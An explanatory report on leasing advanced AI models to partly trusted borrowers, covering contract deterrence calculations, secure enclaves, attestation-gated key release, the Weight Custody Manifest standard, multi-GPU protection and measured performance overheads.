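# Leasing advanced AI models to parties who are not fully trusted: contracts, enclaves and cryptographic guarantees

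## What does it mean to lease an AI model, and why would the two sides distrust each other?

To lease an AI model is to let another party use it, on agreed terms and for an agreed time, without giving that party a copy to keep. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and running the model on an input to get an answer is called *inference*. In a lease, the owner sells inference and has to protect the weights. Most customers send questions over the internet to the owner's computers and get answers back, without ever having access to the file. Protecting the weights is harder when the customer wants the model on its own machines, because anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

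A clear early statement of the problem is the Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published it on 30 November 2023 together with Mithril Security, a start-up that builds on secure hardware. In their scenario an "AI custodian" owns a powerful model. An "AI borrower" wants to run it on its own infrastructure, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights. The custodian therefore wants technical guarantees of three things:

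- the borrower cannot get at the weights directly;
- the custodian receives usage reports it can believe, showing how much computing the borrower does with the model;
- the custodian has an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

The two organisations also built demonstration software, which they described as not yet fit for deployment.

Later documents mostly call the custodian the model owner or model provider. *Provider* is the plainer word, and *borrower* still suits the other side. The *operator* runs the machines and may be the provider, the borrower or another company.

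Companies now sell something close to the 2023 scenario. In *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), dated 2 December, Amazon announced that Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, can run inside customers' own data centres for the first time. The customer supplies space and power, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and operates the machines. Amazon lists the bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras among those interested. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini, available in preview on Dell servers.

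### What the borrower wants

The institute and Mithril wrote their scenario from the custodian's side. They address the borrower's interests in one clause near the end, where they imagine the United States leasing models to allied countries while the ally's data stays confidential, but a real borrower would ask for more than confidentiality.

The borrower would want its prompts, the questions and documents it feeds to the model, to stay private. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk and data crossing a network, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that a prompt sits in readable form in the machine's memory while the model processes it. Kerner also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just been through public disputes over what customer data their systems accessed and retained. The usual remedy is *zero data retention*, a promise by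 the provider not to store prompts and answers once it has served a request. This promise is useful, but the borrower cannot check that the provider keeps it.

The borrower would also want the model it agreed to pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could, on purpose or by accident, serve a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, or a variant with extra training. It could also serve a "quantized" version, in which the provider has rounded the weights to fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. A borrower would struggle to notice any of these substitutions, because the answers might be only slightly worse. Customers of hosted models usually see only a fixed interface and have to check afterwards, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes.

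The customer would also want the service to continue. A bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around a model cannot easily do without it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, judges the new Amazon offer by whether the provider sees the customer's data, and whether the customer can carry on if the provider no longer wants to serve it or is no longer allowed to. The offer does much better than the ordinary cloud on the first question, but Cornelißen's answer to the second is no, because the customer, despite owning the data centre, has no say if the terms change, a model is retired or an export ban arrives.

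Some of these wishes fit together better than others. Secret weights and private prompts do not conflict in principle, since each side wants to hide its own property from the other. Usage reports are compatible with privacy as long as they contain counts and no content. The off-switch conflicts with continuity of service, because the provider wants to be able to stop the model at any time and the borrower wants assurance that the provider won't. Hardware cannot resolve that disagreement, so the two sides have to bargain over it.

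### Why a model is not like a leased car

A car-hire firm also hands something valuable to strangers. It can take that risk because the car is a single object, so a customer who returns it no longer has it. The odometer records the miles driven, and the firm can easily notice a missing car.

A file has none of these properties. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the maker of Claude, puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The Future of Life Institute says a borrower could trivially extract the weights from a model shipped in the ordinary way, and the custodian would not know. At the end of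 the lease, a borrower could delete one copy in front of witnesses and secretly keep another.

Nor can a provider recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about models whose developers publish the weights, but it applies to stolen weights too. The report also warns that people can bypass a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. A provider whose weights are stolen can therefore lose control over what the model will refuse to do, as well as fees.

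Software companies have lived with copying for decades, though, and it is fair to ask why a contract with stiff penalties would not do. Often it probably would. A bank with a licence and a reputation to lose has little reason to steal a model. But consider a borrower that cares only about money. Say a copy is worth *V* to it, the provider would discover the theft with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. The contract deters this borrower only if

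*p* × *F* > *V*.

Silent copying keeps *p* low. If the chance of discovery were one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed twenty times the model's value to deter theft. Few companies could pay that for one of the world's most capable models, and a court might collect nothing from a foreign government. Technical protection is worth its cost in these cases, where the model is very valuable and the provider is unlikely to catch a thief or make one pay. The same calculation applies to a provider that cheats the borrower by quietly serving a cheaper model. The provider gains very little on each answer, but it may serve millions of them, and its chance of getting caught is also low.

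### Who can cheat whom

The opportunity to cheat depends mostly on who controls the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the computation needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. Whoever has complete control of an ordinary computer can therefore read all three. Cohere's *Security Model*, written by the Canadian AI company for its customers, says that the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory unless special hardware prevents it. The table below assumes machines without such hardware.

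| Who controls the machine | What the provider could do | What the borrower could do | What a third company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Read and keep prompts, serve a cheaper model, overstate use, cut off service | Use the model for forbidden purposes, train a rival model on its answers | Not involved |
| The borrower | Deliver a cheaper model, or software that sends prompts back | Copy the weights, understate use, remove limits, carry on after the lease ends, train a rival on the answers | Not involved |
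| A third company | Deliver a cheaper model, read prompts if it runs the serving software, withdraw the model | Use the model for forbidden purposes, train a rival model on its answers | Copy the weights, read the prompts, misreport use, shut down the service |

In every row, the borrower can train a rival model on the answers, which is known as *distillation*. Hiding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the answers have to leave the machine to be useful.

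In NVIDIA's shorter version of this comparison, access over the internet protects the provider's property, running published weights in the customer's own environment protects the customer's data, and NVIDIA's secure hardware protects both. NVIDIA sells that hardware, and its comparison covers only secrecy, not whether the borrower gets the right model or whether the service will continue.

A borrower can also own the building without controlling the machines in it. Under the Amazon arrangement, the computers are in the borrower's data centre but AWS runs them, so the third row applies. Amazon says its latest hardware provides "Zero Operator Access", meaning AWS's own staff cannot reach what runs on it. Cornelißen looked for an independent check of this and found none. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do cite a third-party review of the AWS Nitro System, the design behind the claim, but their paper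 is from June 2025 and Amazon's claim is about a newer generation.

### The basic tools

*Encryption* scrambles data so that only someone with the right *key*, a long secret number, can read it. In a lease, the provider can leave the encrypted weights on the borrower's disk and guard only the key. But the machine must decrypt the weights to compute with them during inference, and a borrower who controls an ordinary machine could then copy them out of memory.

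A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. A lease can therefore use a hash to identify the exact model it covers. A quantized version of that model would have a different hash, even if its answers were very similar. The hash only identifies the file, so the borrower can't use it to judge whether the model is any good.

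A *digital signature* works with a pair of linked keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that this signer produced it and that nobody has altered it since. For a lease, this means that one side can check a usage report or a statement about the model even if the report passed through the other side's computers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines the last two tools to certify which model ran:

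σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(weights), nonce)

Here *sk* is the private key, and the *nonce* is a number used only once, so nobody can pass off an old signature as a new one. The signature σ is only as trustworthy as the holder of *sk*. If the provider holds it, the provider can sign the hash of the expensive model and serve the cheap one. In this design, the secure hardware holds the key.

That hardware is the *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the chip isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. Phones have had them for years. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which guards biometric data and keys. In a lease, an enclave on the borrower's premises can decrypt the weights without showing them to the borrower. Mithril Security's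 *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* compares this to DRM, the copy protection on films and music, with the custodian as the film studio. Mithril adds that enclaves can also protect the user, who can send private data to one on the provider's premises without the provider being able to read it.

A provider still needs a way to check that it is dealing with a real enclave and not a program imitating one. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by the chip, identifying the software running in a genuine enclave. It includes a *measurement*, which is a hash of that software, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The provider can use attestation to check the enclave before handing over the key, a step called *key release*. A device must prove that it is in an approved state before it receives the model or the key, and *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026)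 regards this gatekeeping as the most useful thing enclaves do for models on remote devices.

Attestation still requires trust, but shifts much of it to the chip manufacturer, which may not be a party to the lease. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes enclaves for a public funding body, acknowledges that the strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the manufacturer's attestation system.

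The enclave has limits that matter to both sides. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator can still power off the machine, block its network connection or refuse to start the software, so the enclave gives a borrower that relies on a third company's machines secrecy but no assurance of service. The document also excludes physical attacks and malicious software supplied by the model provider. The second exclusion leaves the borrower exposed, because the provider usually decides what runs inside the enclave. If the provider builds a leak into the program, the attestation will still be genuine, since it confirms only which program is running.

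## How are models licensed today, and what would an enclave add to each arrangement?

Providers have mostly sold access to their models without enclaves. Some keep the weights on their own machines, some hand them to a company they trust, and some publish them under a licence. A contract covers whatever the arrangement does not prevent, and how well it works depends largely on what the provider can see.

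### Access without the weights

In the most familiar arrangement, the customer pays by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The provider counts both the tokens the customer sends and the tokens the model produces. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

The provider measures usage itself, so the customer can't understate it. The provider has much more trouble telling what the customer does with the answers. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers, but a customer collecting answers for distillation may send much the same requests as one building a tutoring service. A high volume of requests could expose the distillation, unless the customer spreads them over many accounts. A provider that has promised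 zero data retention also has less evidence to review later.

An enclave would mostly help these customers, by hiding their prompts from the provider's staff and confirming which model is running. It would not make the weights any safer from them, since they already have no access to the weights. Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens without showing the customer all of them. A program inside an enclave could also count the tokens and sign the total, so that the customer would not have to trust the provider's count.

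A customer with heavy, steady demand may prefer to pay for capacity. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many companies' models through one interface, has sold guaranteed throughput at an hourly price. AWS also lets customers reserve whole machines through "Capacity Reservations". The customer pays for the time whether or not it uses it, so neither side has much reason to falsify the token count. The provider still can't see how the customer uses the answers, and the customer now has to worry about whether it is really getting the capacity it pays for. Since each chip signs attestations with its own key, a customer could in principle count the chips that serve it and check which model they run.

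### Resale through a cloud company

Many companies buy a model from the cloud company that already hosts their data. AWS sells Claude in two ways, which differ in who runs the model. On Bedrock, according to AWS, "AWS operates the inference stack". Anthropic lists AWS as the company that bills the customer, sets the limits on use and processes the data. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, sets the limits and processes the data, while AWS handles logins and billing.

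On Bedrock, Anthropic already lets another company, AWS, run its model, and the weights must be on machines that AWS manages. The custodian's problem from the 2023 scenario therefore exists between Anthropic and Amazon, but both have strong financial reasons not to steal from each other. *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* (Albertson, 2026) reports that Amazon announced a further investment of up to 25 billion dollars in Anthropic this year. TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude platform into AWS accounts* puts Anthropic's commitment to AWS technology at more than 100 billion dollars over ten years.

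This doesn't let Anthropic see what the customers are doing. When AWS processes the data, Anthropic depends on AWS to notice forbidden uses and to measure usage for any payment that varies with it. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model instead. TechInformed reports that AWS's logging service captures requests to the platform, although the customer has to switch on the logging of inference itself. These logs give the customer a record to check against from a different company than the one running the model.

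An enclave would do more here than in a direct sale, because three parties have something to hide or check. It could hide the weights from the cloud company, and the customer's prompts from both the cloud company and the developer. It could also produce a usage count that all three accept.

### Downloadable weights

Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, lets people download the weights for free. A company must ask for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 was released, and no one may use the model for anything on Meta's list of prohibited uses.

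The size limit is easier to enforce than the ban on certain uses. The limit is sensible because few companies have 700 million users, and one of them could hardly hide its size and would struggle to build a major product on Llama without anybody finding out. By contrast, someone who has downloaded the model can run it in private for a prohibited use, and Meta receives no prompts, no usage counts and no other sign that the model is running.

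An enclave can't repair the rest afterwards, since anyone may already have a readable copy. For its next model, a provider could publish only encrypted weights and release the key only to approved enclaves. But that would be leasing a closed model that users can easily download. Users would lose much of what draws them to open weights, including the freedom to alter the model and the knowledge that nobody can take it away. Cornelißen recommends open models to organisations that must be able to continue without the provider, and notes that Amazon has just released one. Moore (2026) covered that release in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* on the day Amazon announced its Claude offer.

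### A closed model in the customer's building

Before December 2026, an AWS customer that wanted Claude had to call it from one of AWS's regions, which are its clusters of data centres. On 2 December, AWS added Claude to AI Factories, a service launched a year earlier through which it builds a private piece of its cloud on the customer's site.

AWS supplies the AI chips (its own Trainium chips or NVIDIA's), networking, storage and databases. It keeps control of the equipment after installing it. In its answers to customers' questions, AWS states that "only AWS personnel are authorized to operate AWS AI Factories infrastructure and services". Each installation serves one customer, or a group the customer chooses, such as the agencies of one government. AWS expects deployment to take three to six months once the site is ready.

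The commercial terms are mostly private. AWS sets the price case by case, after assessing the site and configuration with the customer. It offers models "without the need to negotiate separate agreements with individual model providers", so the customer negotiates mainly with AWS rather than Anthropic. Customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, but access to the Fable models depends on the country. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026), a guide for company IT teams, found no list of these countries in Amazon's announcement, and no statement of whether the offer is generally available or still in preview.

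Security depends on Nitro, the system behind AWS's claim of "Zero Operator Access". AWS says "there is no mechanism" for its personnel or systems to log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of the machines running on it. The new version, Nitro v7, covers both Trainium and NVIDIA chips. Amazon also says that model providers have no access to customer content, and that neither they nor AWS train models on it. These are Amazon's own assurances, and KBY Technologies advises customers to get them written into the service terms and to ask how AWS audits them.

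All of this protects the customer's data from AWS and Anthropic. The custodian of 2023 wanted protection in the opposite direction, and the published accounts contain very little about that. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but the statement doesn't list them. AWS's answers to customers don't explain how it keeps customers from getting the weights. Cornelißen found no statement of who owns the weights and no suggestion that the customer may take them away.

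*AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon names Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' premises. Nitro may therefore guard the weights too, but the article describes only how it isolates the customer's data. The weights may sit in an enclave that receives its key after attestation, but Anthropic may equally be relying on AWS to keep customers away from the machines.

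AWS probably provides much of the protection in either case. In the 2023 scenario, the borrower runs the machines and the custodian has nobody on site, so the custodian needs cryptography to protect its interests. An AI Factory stands in the customer's building, but AWS controls the administration of the machines, knows how much the customer uses, and could report a customer that tried to open a server.

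An enclave with attestation would let Anthropic check the machines itself instead of relying on AWS's word. Anthropic may not feel much need for that, given the large financial ties between the two companies. The need would be greater with an unfamiliar operator, and greatest if the customer ran the machines. The customer also has a reason to want independent evidence, because Amazon measures the customer's use, would be the main witness in a dispute, and is a large investor in Anthropic.

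The installation also stays connected to AWS. Customers manage it through the console and interfaces of a "parent" region, while AWS says their data and the model's computations remain on site "unless you explicitly choose to integrate with AWS Region services". Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) points out that running the model locally does not make the whole service independent of AWS's public cloud. Cornelißen found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running it without a network connection, so customers should not assume that this is possible.

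It is unclear whether anyone uses the offer yet. Amazon describes Akbank, Petrobras and the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex as "looking to" bring Claude on-premises. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) says Akbank already uses it for customer support and risk management. Amazon's account is more likely to be right, because Amazon would have good reason to announce a working installation at a bank, and a new site takes months to build. Akbank could have had an AI Factory before Claude became available on it, but Amazon does not say so.

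The same expansion includes OpenAI's models, which AI Factories can now run in customers' data centres, according to Business Quarter and Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026). Business Quarter cites Anthropic's confirmation that Claude's inputs and outputs stay on the premises, but gives no matching statement from OpenAI. OpenAI was already selling through AWS. In its announcement from the same conference, OpenAI (2026) says that its models have been on Bedrock for less than six months and have grown faster there than any other provider's.

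If neither Anthropic nor AWS can read a customer's prompts, neither can detect misuse by reading them, whether the customer is using Claude for something forbidden or collecting answers to train a rival model. Lauren Polansky, who works on product at Anthropic, therefore seems too optimistic in telling Albertson that data security, privacy and safety "used to be in conflict with one another and now they're not". Software on the protected machine could look for misuse and report only what it finds, but somebody has to write that software and both sides have to accept it.

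The table compares the five arrangements. Its last column assumes that the enclave works as its makers intend.

| Arrangement | What the customer pays for | What the provider could miss | What an enclave would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per token | Tokens sent and produced | Distillation and forbidden uses that look like ordinary requests | Private prompts, proof of which model ran, a signed token count |
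| Reserved capacity | Machine time or throughput, used or not | Distillation and forbidden uses | Private prompts, proof of which model runs and on how many chips |
| Resale through a cloud company | Usually tokens, on the cloud company's bill | Forbidden uses, and errors in the cloud company's count | Weights hidden from the cloud company, a count that all three parties can check |
| Downloadable weights | Often nothing, subject to conditions | Almost any private use | Nothing for weights already published; for a new model, control in exchange for openness |
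| Closed model in the customer's building | A negotiated price for equipment, services and models | Forbidden uses and distillation, if nobody can read the prompts | A check on the machines that does not depend on the operator's word |

### When a bare contract deters

A breach that the provider could miss is not necessarily one that the borrower will commit. For a borrower that cares only about money, the earlier test compared the expected penalty with the value of a copy. Technical protection adds the cost of defeating it, *C*. With *G* for the borrower's gain, *D* for the damages it would have to pay and *p* for the chance that the provider can prove the breach, the breach pays if

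*G* > *C* + *pD*

Suppose a borrower would gain $50 million by copying the weights, and the contract sets damages at $200 million. With no technical protection, *C* is zero. If the chance of proof is 0.2, expected damages are $40 million, so the borrower can expect to gain $10 million by copying. A modest improvement in the evidence, raising the chance of proof to 0.3, would be enough to deter the borrower. Expected damages would then be $60 million, and the borrower could expect to lose $10 million by copying.

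If the chance of proof is back at 0.2 but the provider has put the weights in an enclave that would cost 20 million dollars to break, the borrower faces that cost plus 40 million in expected damages. The total is again 60 million, so the contract now deters. With these numbers, the enclave deters as much as raising the chance of proof by ten percentage points would.

Rearranging the formula gives the chance of proof at which the borrower breaks even:

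*p* = (*G* − *C*) / *D*

This is 25% without the enclave and 15% with it. An enclave can therefore be worth having even if a determined attacker could break it, provided that the attack is expensive and the contract supplies the remaining deterrence. An enclave may also help the provider prove a breach in court, because signed usage records are better evidence than an unusual invoice.

Distillation is harder to deter because the borrower has no protection to break, so *C* is close to zero however good the enclave is. Hiding the prompts also makes distillation harder to prove. If it cut the chance of proof to 0.1, expected damages would fall to 20 million dollars, and distillation worth 50 million to the borrower would be profitable. Deterring it would require damages of more than 500 million. The provider can't always set damages that high, because English and American courts may refuse to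 enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

The formula also leaves out some reasons to stay honest. A borrower caught cheating would probably lose access to the provider's next model, which may soon be worth more than the stolen one. The borrower might also pay for an attack on the enclave that fails.

Other omissions make the calculation understate the risk. Breaking an enclave may become much cheaper once somebody has worked out a method and shared it, so the 20 million dollar cost may deter the first thief but not later ones. *G* also measures only the borrower's gain, but a theft worth 50 million dollars to the borrower could cost the provider far more and could harm people who never signed the contract.

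*D* must be the amount the borrower would actually pay, which may be less than the contract specifies or a court awards. A borrower abroad may keep its assets where the provider's courts can't reach them, and a foreign government may claim immunity from being sued. If the chance of collecting a judgment is only one half, the borrower facing a 0.3 chance of proof expects to pay 30 million dollars instead of 60 million, and copying the model becomes profitable again. If the provider could never collect, the contract would not deter copying, which would be profitable whenever *G* exceeds *C*. An enclave that costs 20 million dollars to break would then not deter a government with 50 million to gain.

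## How does an enclave stop the borrower from copying the model?

The borrower can have the encrypted model file as long as it never gets the key. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, by Confidential AI, a company that hosts models in enclaves, describes a design in which the file is decrypted only inside an enclave running a program that the provider has approved.

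In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside enclaves, released a format for this handover called the *Weight Custody Manifest* (WCM), with a specification, software for developers and a set of tests. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview. WCM sets out the whole exchange publicly, so it makes a good example to follow from start to finish.

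### From encrypted file to running model

The provider first encrypts the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes shipping them as container images, the packages companies already use to distribute software. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* also allows the enclave to fetch the encrypted weights after it starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store an encrypted model and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. A borrower could do the same without stealing the file, because the provider delivers it. By the time the model can be decrypted, it will probably have lost most of its commercial value, but someone could still use it to cause harm.

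The key can't travel in the same package, because the serving program is normally not encrypted and the borrower could find any secret inside it. The program therefore starts without the key and requests it from a *key broker*, a service that holds the key and decides who may have it.

In WCM, the broker decides by consulting the manifest, which identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the programs that may use them, and states what evidence the hardware must supply. Both the provider (the "builder") and whoever runs the broker (here, the "custodian") must sign the manifest, so neither can quietly add a program to the list. A borrower could still write a permissive manifest and sign it with two keys of its own, so the broker accepts only a manifest whose identity the broker's operator has fixed in advance.

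When the borrower starts the serving program, the hardware measures it. If the borrower has added a line of code that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, the measurement changes and is not on the approved list, so the broker doesn't release the key. Confidential AI's design also checks the start-up settings, so the borrower can't get the key by running the approved program with different settings.

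The borrower might instead record the evidence from a proper launch and send it again later. To block this, the broker sends a fresh nonce, called a *challenge*, which the evidence must include. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits of the enclaves that run WhatsApp's AI features, found that the system's attestation did not guarantee freshness. According to heise's *Writing Help*, an attacker could have kept using software that had once passed as secure, even after someone found it vulnerable. WhatsApp's enclaves protect users from Meta, but the same gap would weaken a lease.

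The chip then signs the measurement and the challenge. An ordinary program imitating an enclave can put the right measurement in a message, but it can't produce the signature. NVIDIA's GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic, have the signing key built in at the factory. Software and the host machine never have access to the key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

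The broker checks the signature against a chain of certificates, which are signed statements linking the chip's key to its manufacturer. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates and that the evidence matches the current challenge. These checks keep out fake chips and chips the manufacturer knows are compromised.

A genuine chip may still run old firmware with a known flaw, so the broker should also insist on a minimum patch level. Trail of Bits found that the WhatsApp system did not check the patch level a machine reported against the chip's certificate. New flaws appear often enough for this to matter. *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), from Flashbots, a company that runs services in Intel's enclaves, covers four Intel disclosures. They include flaws in the enclave technology itself and in Intel's library for verifying attestations, so the broker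 may need patches too.

The auditors also found that the WhatsApp attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines. According to heise, an attacker could have used a suitable chip compromised elsewhere. A provider can reduce this risk by approving only the individual chips that the lease covers.

A cleverer borrower might leave the approved enclave alone and try to intercept its key. It could pass the challenge to the enclave, forward the genuine evidence to the broker, and keep the reply. To prevent this, the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in the evidence. In simplified form, the enclave sends

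*E* = Sign<sub>chip</sub>(*m*, *n*, Hash(*pk*))

where *m* is the measurement, *n* the challenge and *pk* the temporary public key. The broker replies with

*R* = Enc<sub>*pk*</sub>(*K*)

where *K* is the key to the weights. Only the enclave holds the private key that opens *R*, so the borrower has intercepted a message it can't read. If the borrower substitutes its own public key for *pk*, the hash changes and the chip's signature no longer matches.

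The enclave can now decrypt the weights, but a borrower who copies the disk, records the network traffic or dumps the machine's memory gets only encrypted data.

All of this depends on who controls the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it. The provider's own cloud account is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's login could edit the release policy. A server that the provider runs itself avoids this, but the provider must then build a secure key service and check attestations correctly, both of which are hard. The broker can also run inside the serving enclave, so that the key never leaves it. They say the research organisation RAND effectively requires this last option for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

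Whichever the provider chooses, the borrower should not control a broker protected only by software rules, because the borrower could then release the key to itself. The paper also recommends logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the broker offline except when an enclave needs it.

### What OPAQUE tested

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique runs the public WCM example. The software creates a manifest, signs it with the builder's and custodian's keys, and fixes its identity at the broker. It then makes two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The first contains the approved measurement, and the broker releases the key. The second contains a changed measurement, representing a modified serving program, and the broker refuses because it is not on the accepted list.

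The example shows that the release rule works as written, but it uses no enclave. Pogorelec reports that the broker and the serving program run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique adds that the example does not demonstrate encrypted key delivery, so it can't show that the defence against interception works.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real chips: an NVIDIA H100, and separate AMD and Intel servers hosted on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These tests are better evidence that the protocol fits existing hardware, but they don't show how the system would hold up against a borrower who controls the machines and is trying to cheat, since a cloud company has little reason to attack a customer's test.

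The public test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release rule, custody of the weights while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. All 91 passed, but they use synthetic certificate roots, and none verifies a GPU's cryptographic evidence. A broker could pass every case and still mishandle a real certificate or accept a bad GPU. The missing GPU check is the more serious omission because a large model runs mostly on GPUs.

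A provider would have to repeat the exchange on the machines it means to use, and should try to make it fail, for example by separately presenting an altered program, a revoked certificate and an old challenge, and confirming that the broker refuses each one. Even a broker that passes these tests could not tell a chip's own signature from one made with a signing key physically extracted from it.

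### When the model runs on many chips

The basic exchange protects the weights inside one enclave on a central processor (CPU). Large models also need *accelerators*, such as GPUs, so the weights have to move from the CPU to these chips without the borrower reading them. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic describe two ways to do this.

With *native support*, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. The decryption key can go straight to the accelerator, so the CPU only passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, an enclave on the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. Red Hat describes this second version for NVIDIA's GPUs. The data travels to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it into a region of memory that hardware firewalls block the host from accessing.

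Accelerators without these features can use *bridging* instead. Either the hardware gives a CPU enclave exclusive access to the accelerator, or the provider treats an entire virtual machine, including the attached accelerator, as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight" because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. This weakness may be tolerable in a cloud company's guarded data centre, but native support matters more in a lease where the borrower can open the server.

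Either way, the provider splits a large model across several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results as they work through each answer. Someone who recorded enough of the numbers entering and leaving part of the model might be able to work out the weights in that part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators outside the scope of their 2025 paper. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts the links between up to eight GPUs in one machine.

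Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200 GPU, or 1,464 gigabytes across eight. At one byte per weight, that is enough for a model with a trillion weights and some working space, but not for one with two trillion. To fit a larger model, the provider could round its weights to fewer digits or spread it over more machines.

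Spreading a model across machines is harder with the protection on. In Asad and Grunseid's setup, GPUs in different machines can't send data directly to each other. The data has to pass through both machines' CPUs, over the slower encrypted connections. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack, which would remove this limit for most models.

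The broker then needs evidence for every GPU as well as for the CPU, because one unprotected GPU could expose its share of the weights. It also needs assurance that they all belong to the same protected system. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft submitted to an internet standards body, lists joint CPU and GPU attestation among the standards that engineers are still working on. Until they finish, a provider has to rely largely on each manufacturer's own method.

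### What the protection costs in speed

Measured slowdowns from encryption range from about 1% to more than a third. Asad and Grunseid explain much of the difference. They compared the same machine with the protection on and off, and found that the delays came from communication, while the GPU's arithmetic ran at nearly full speed.

Every command from the CPU to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, because the channel between them is encrypted. The added time per step is therefore roughly

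*t* = *N* × 12 µs

where *N* is the number of commands. In a test with a model of 9 billion weights, each step needed about 185 commands, which predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28, and the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this by recording the commands in advance and sending them together. In an artificial test, recording the whole step cut the time penalty from 141% to 4%.

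Software can't remove the second overhead, which comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. It is highest while the model processes a prompt and lower while it generates the answer. When MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, was served on eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers but by only about 3% with 2,048-token answers. The slowdown would therefore be greatest for a borrower that gives the model long documents and wants one-line answers.

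Loading the weights is also slow. In one of their tests, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. If each of eight GPUs loads an eighth of a terabyte at that rate, loading takes about 36 seconds instead of 2.4, assuming the disks keep up. This delay hardly matters for a leased model that stays in memory for weeks, but it matters a great deal to an operator that keeps swapping models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found that when models were swapped on a single H100, throughput was 45 to 70% higher without the protection.

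In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) kept one model loaded at a time on the same type of GPU and still found gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%. Both these papers express the gap as a percentage of the slower, protected speed. The table converts their figures to the share of normal throughput lost, to match the others.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
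|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, short answers | Eight B200s | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 1.9 to 11.1%, lower for longer prompts |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 34 to 39% |
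| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 1.0 to 7.5% |
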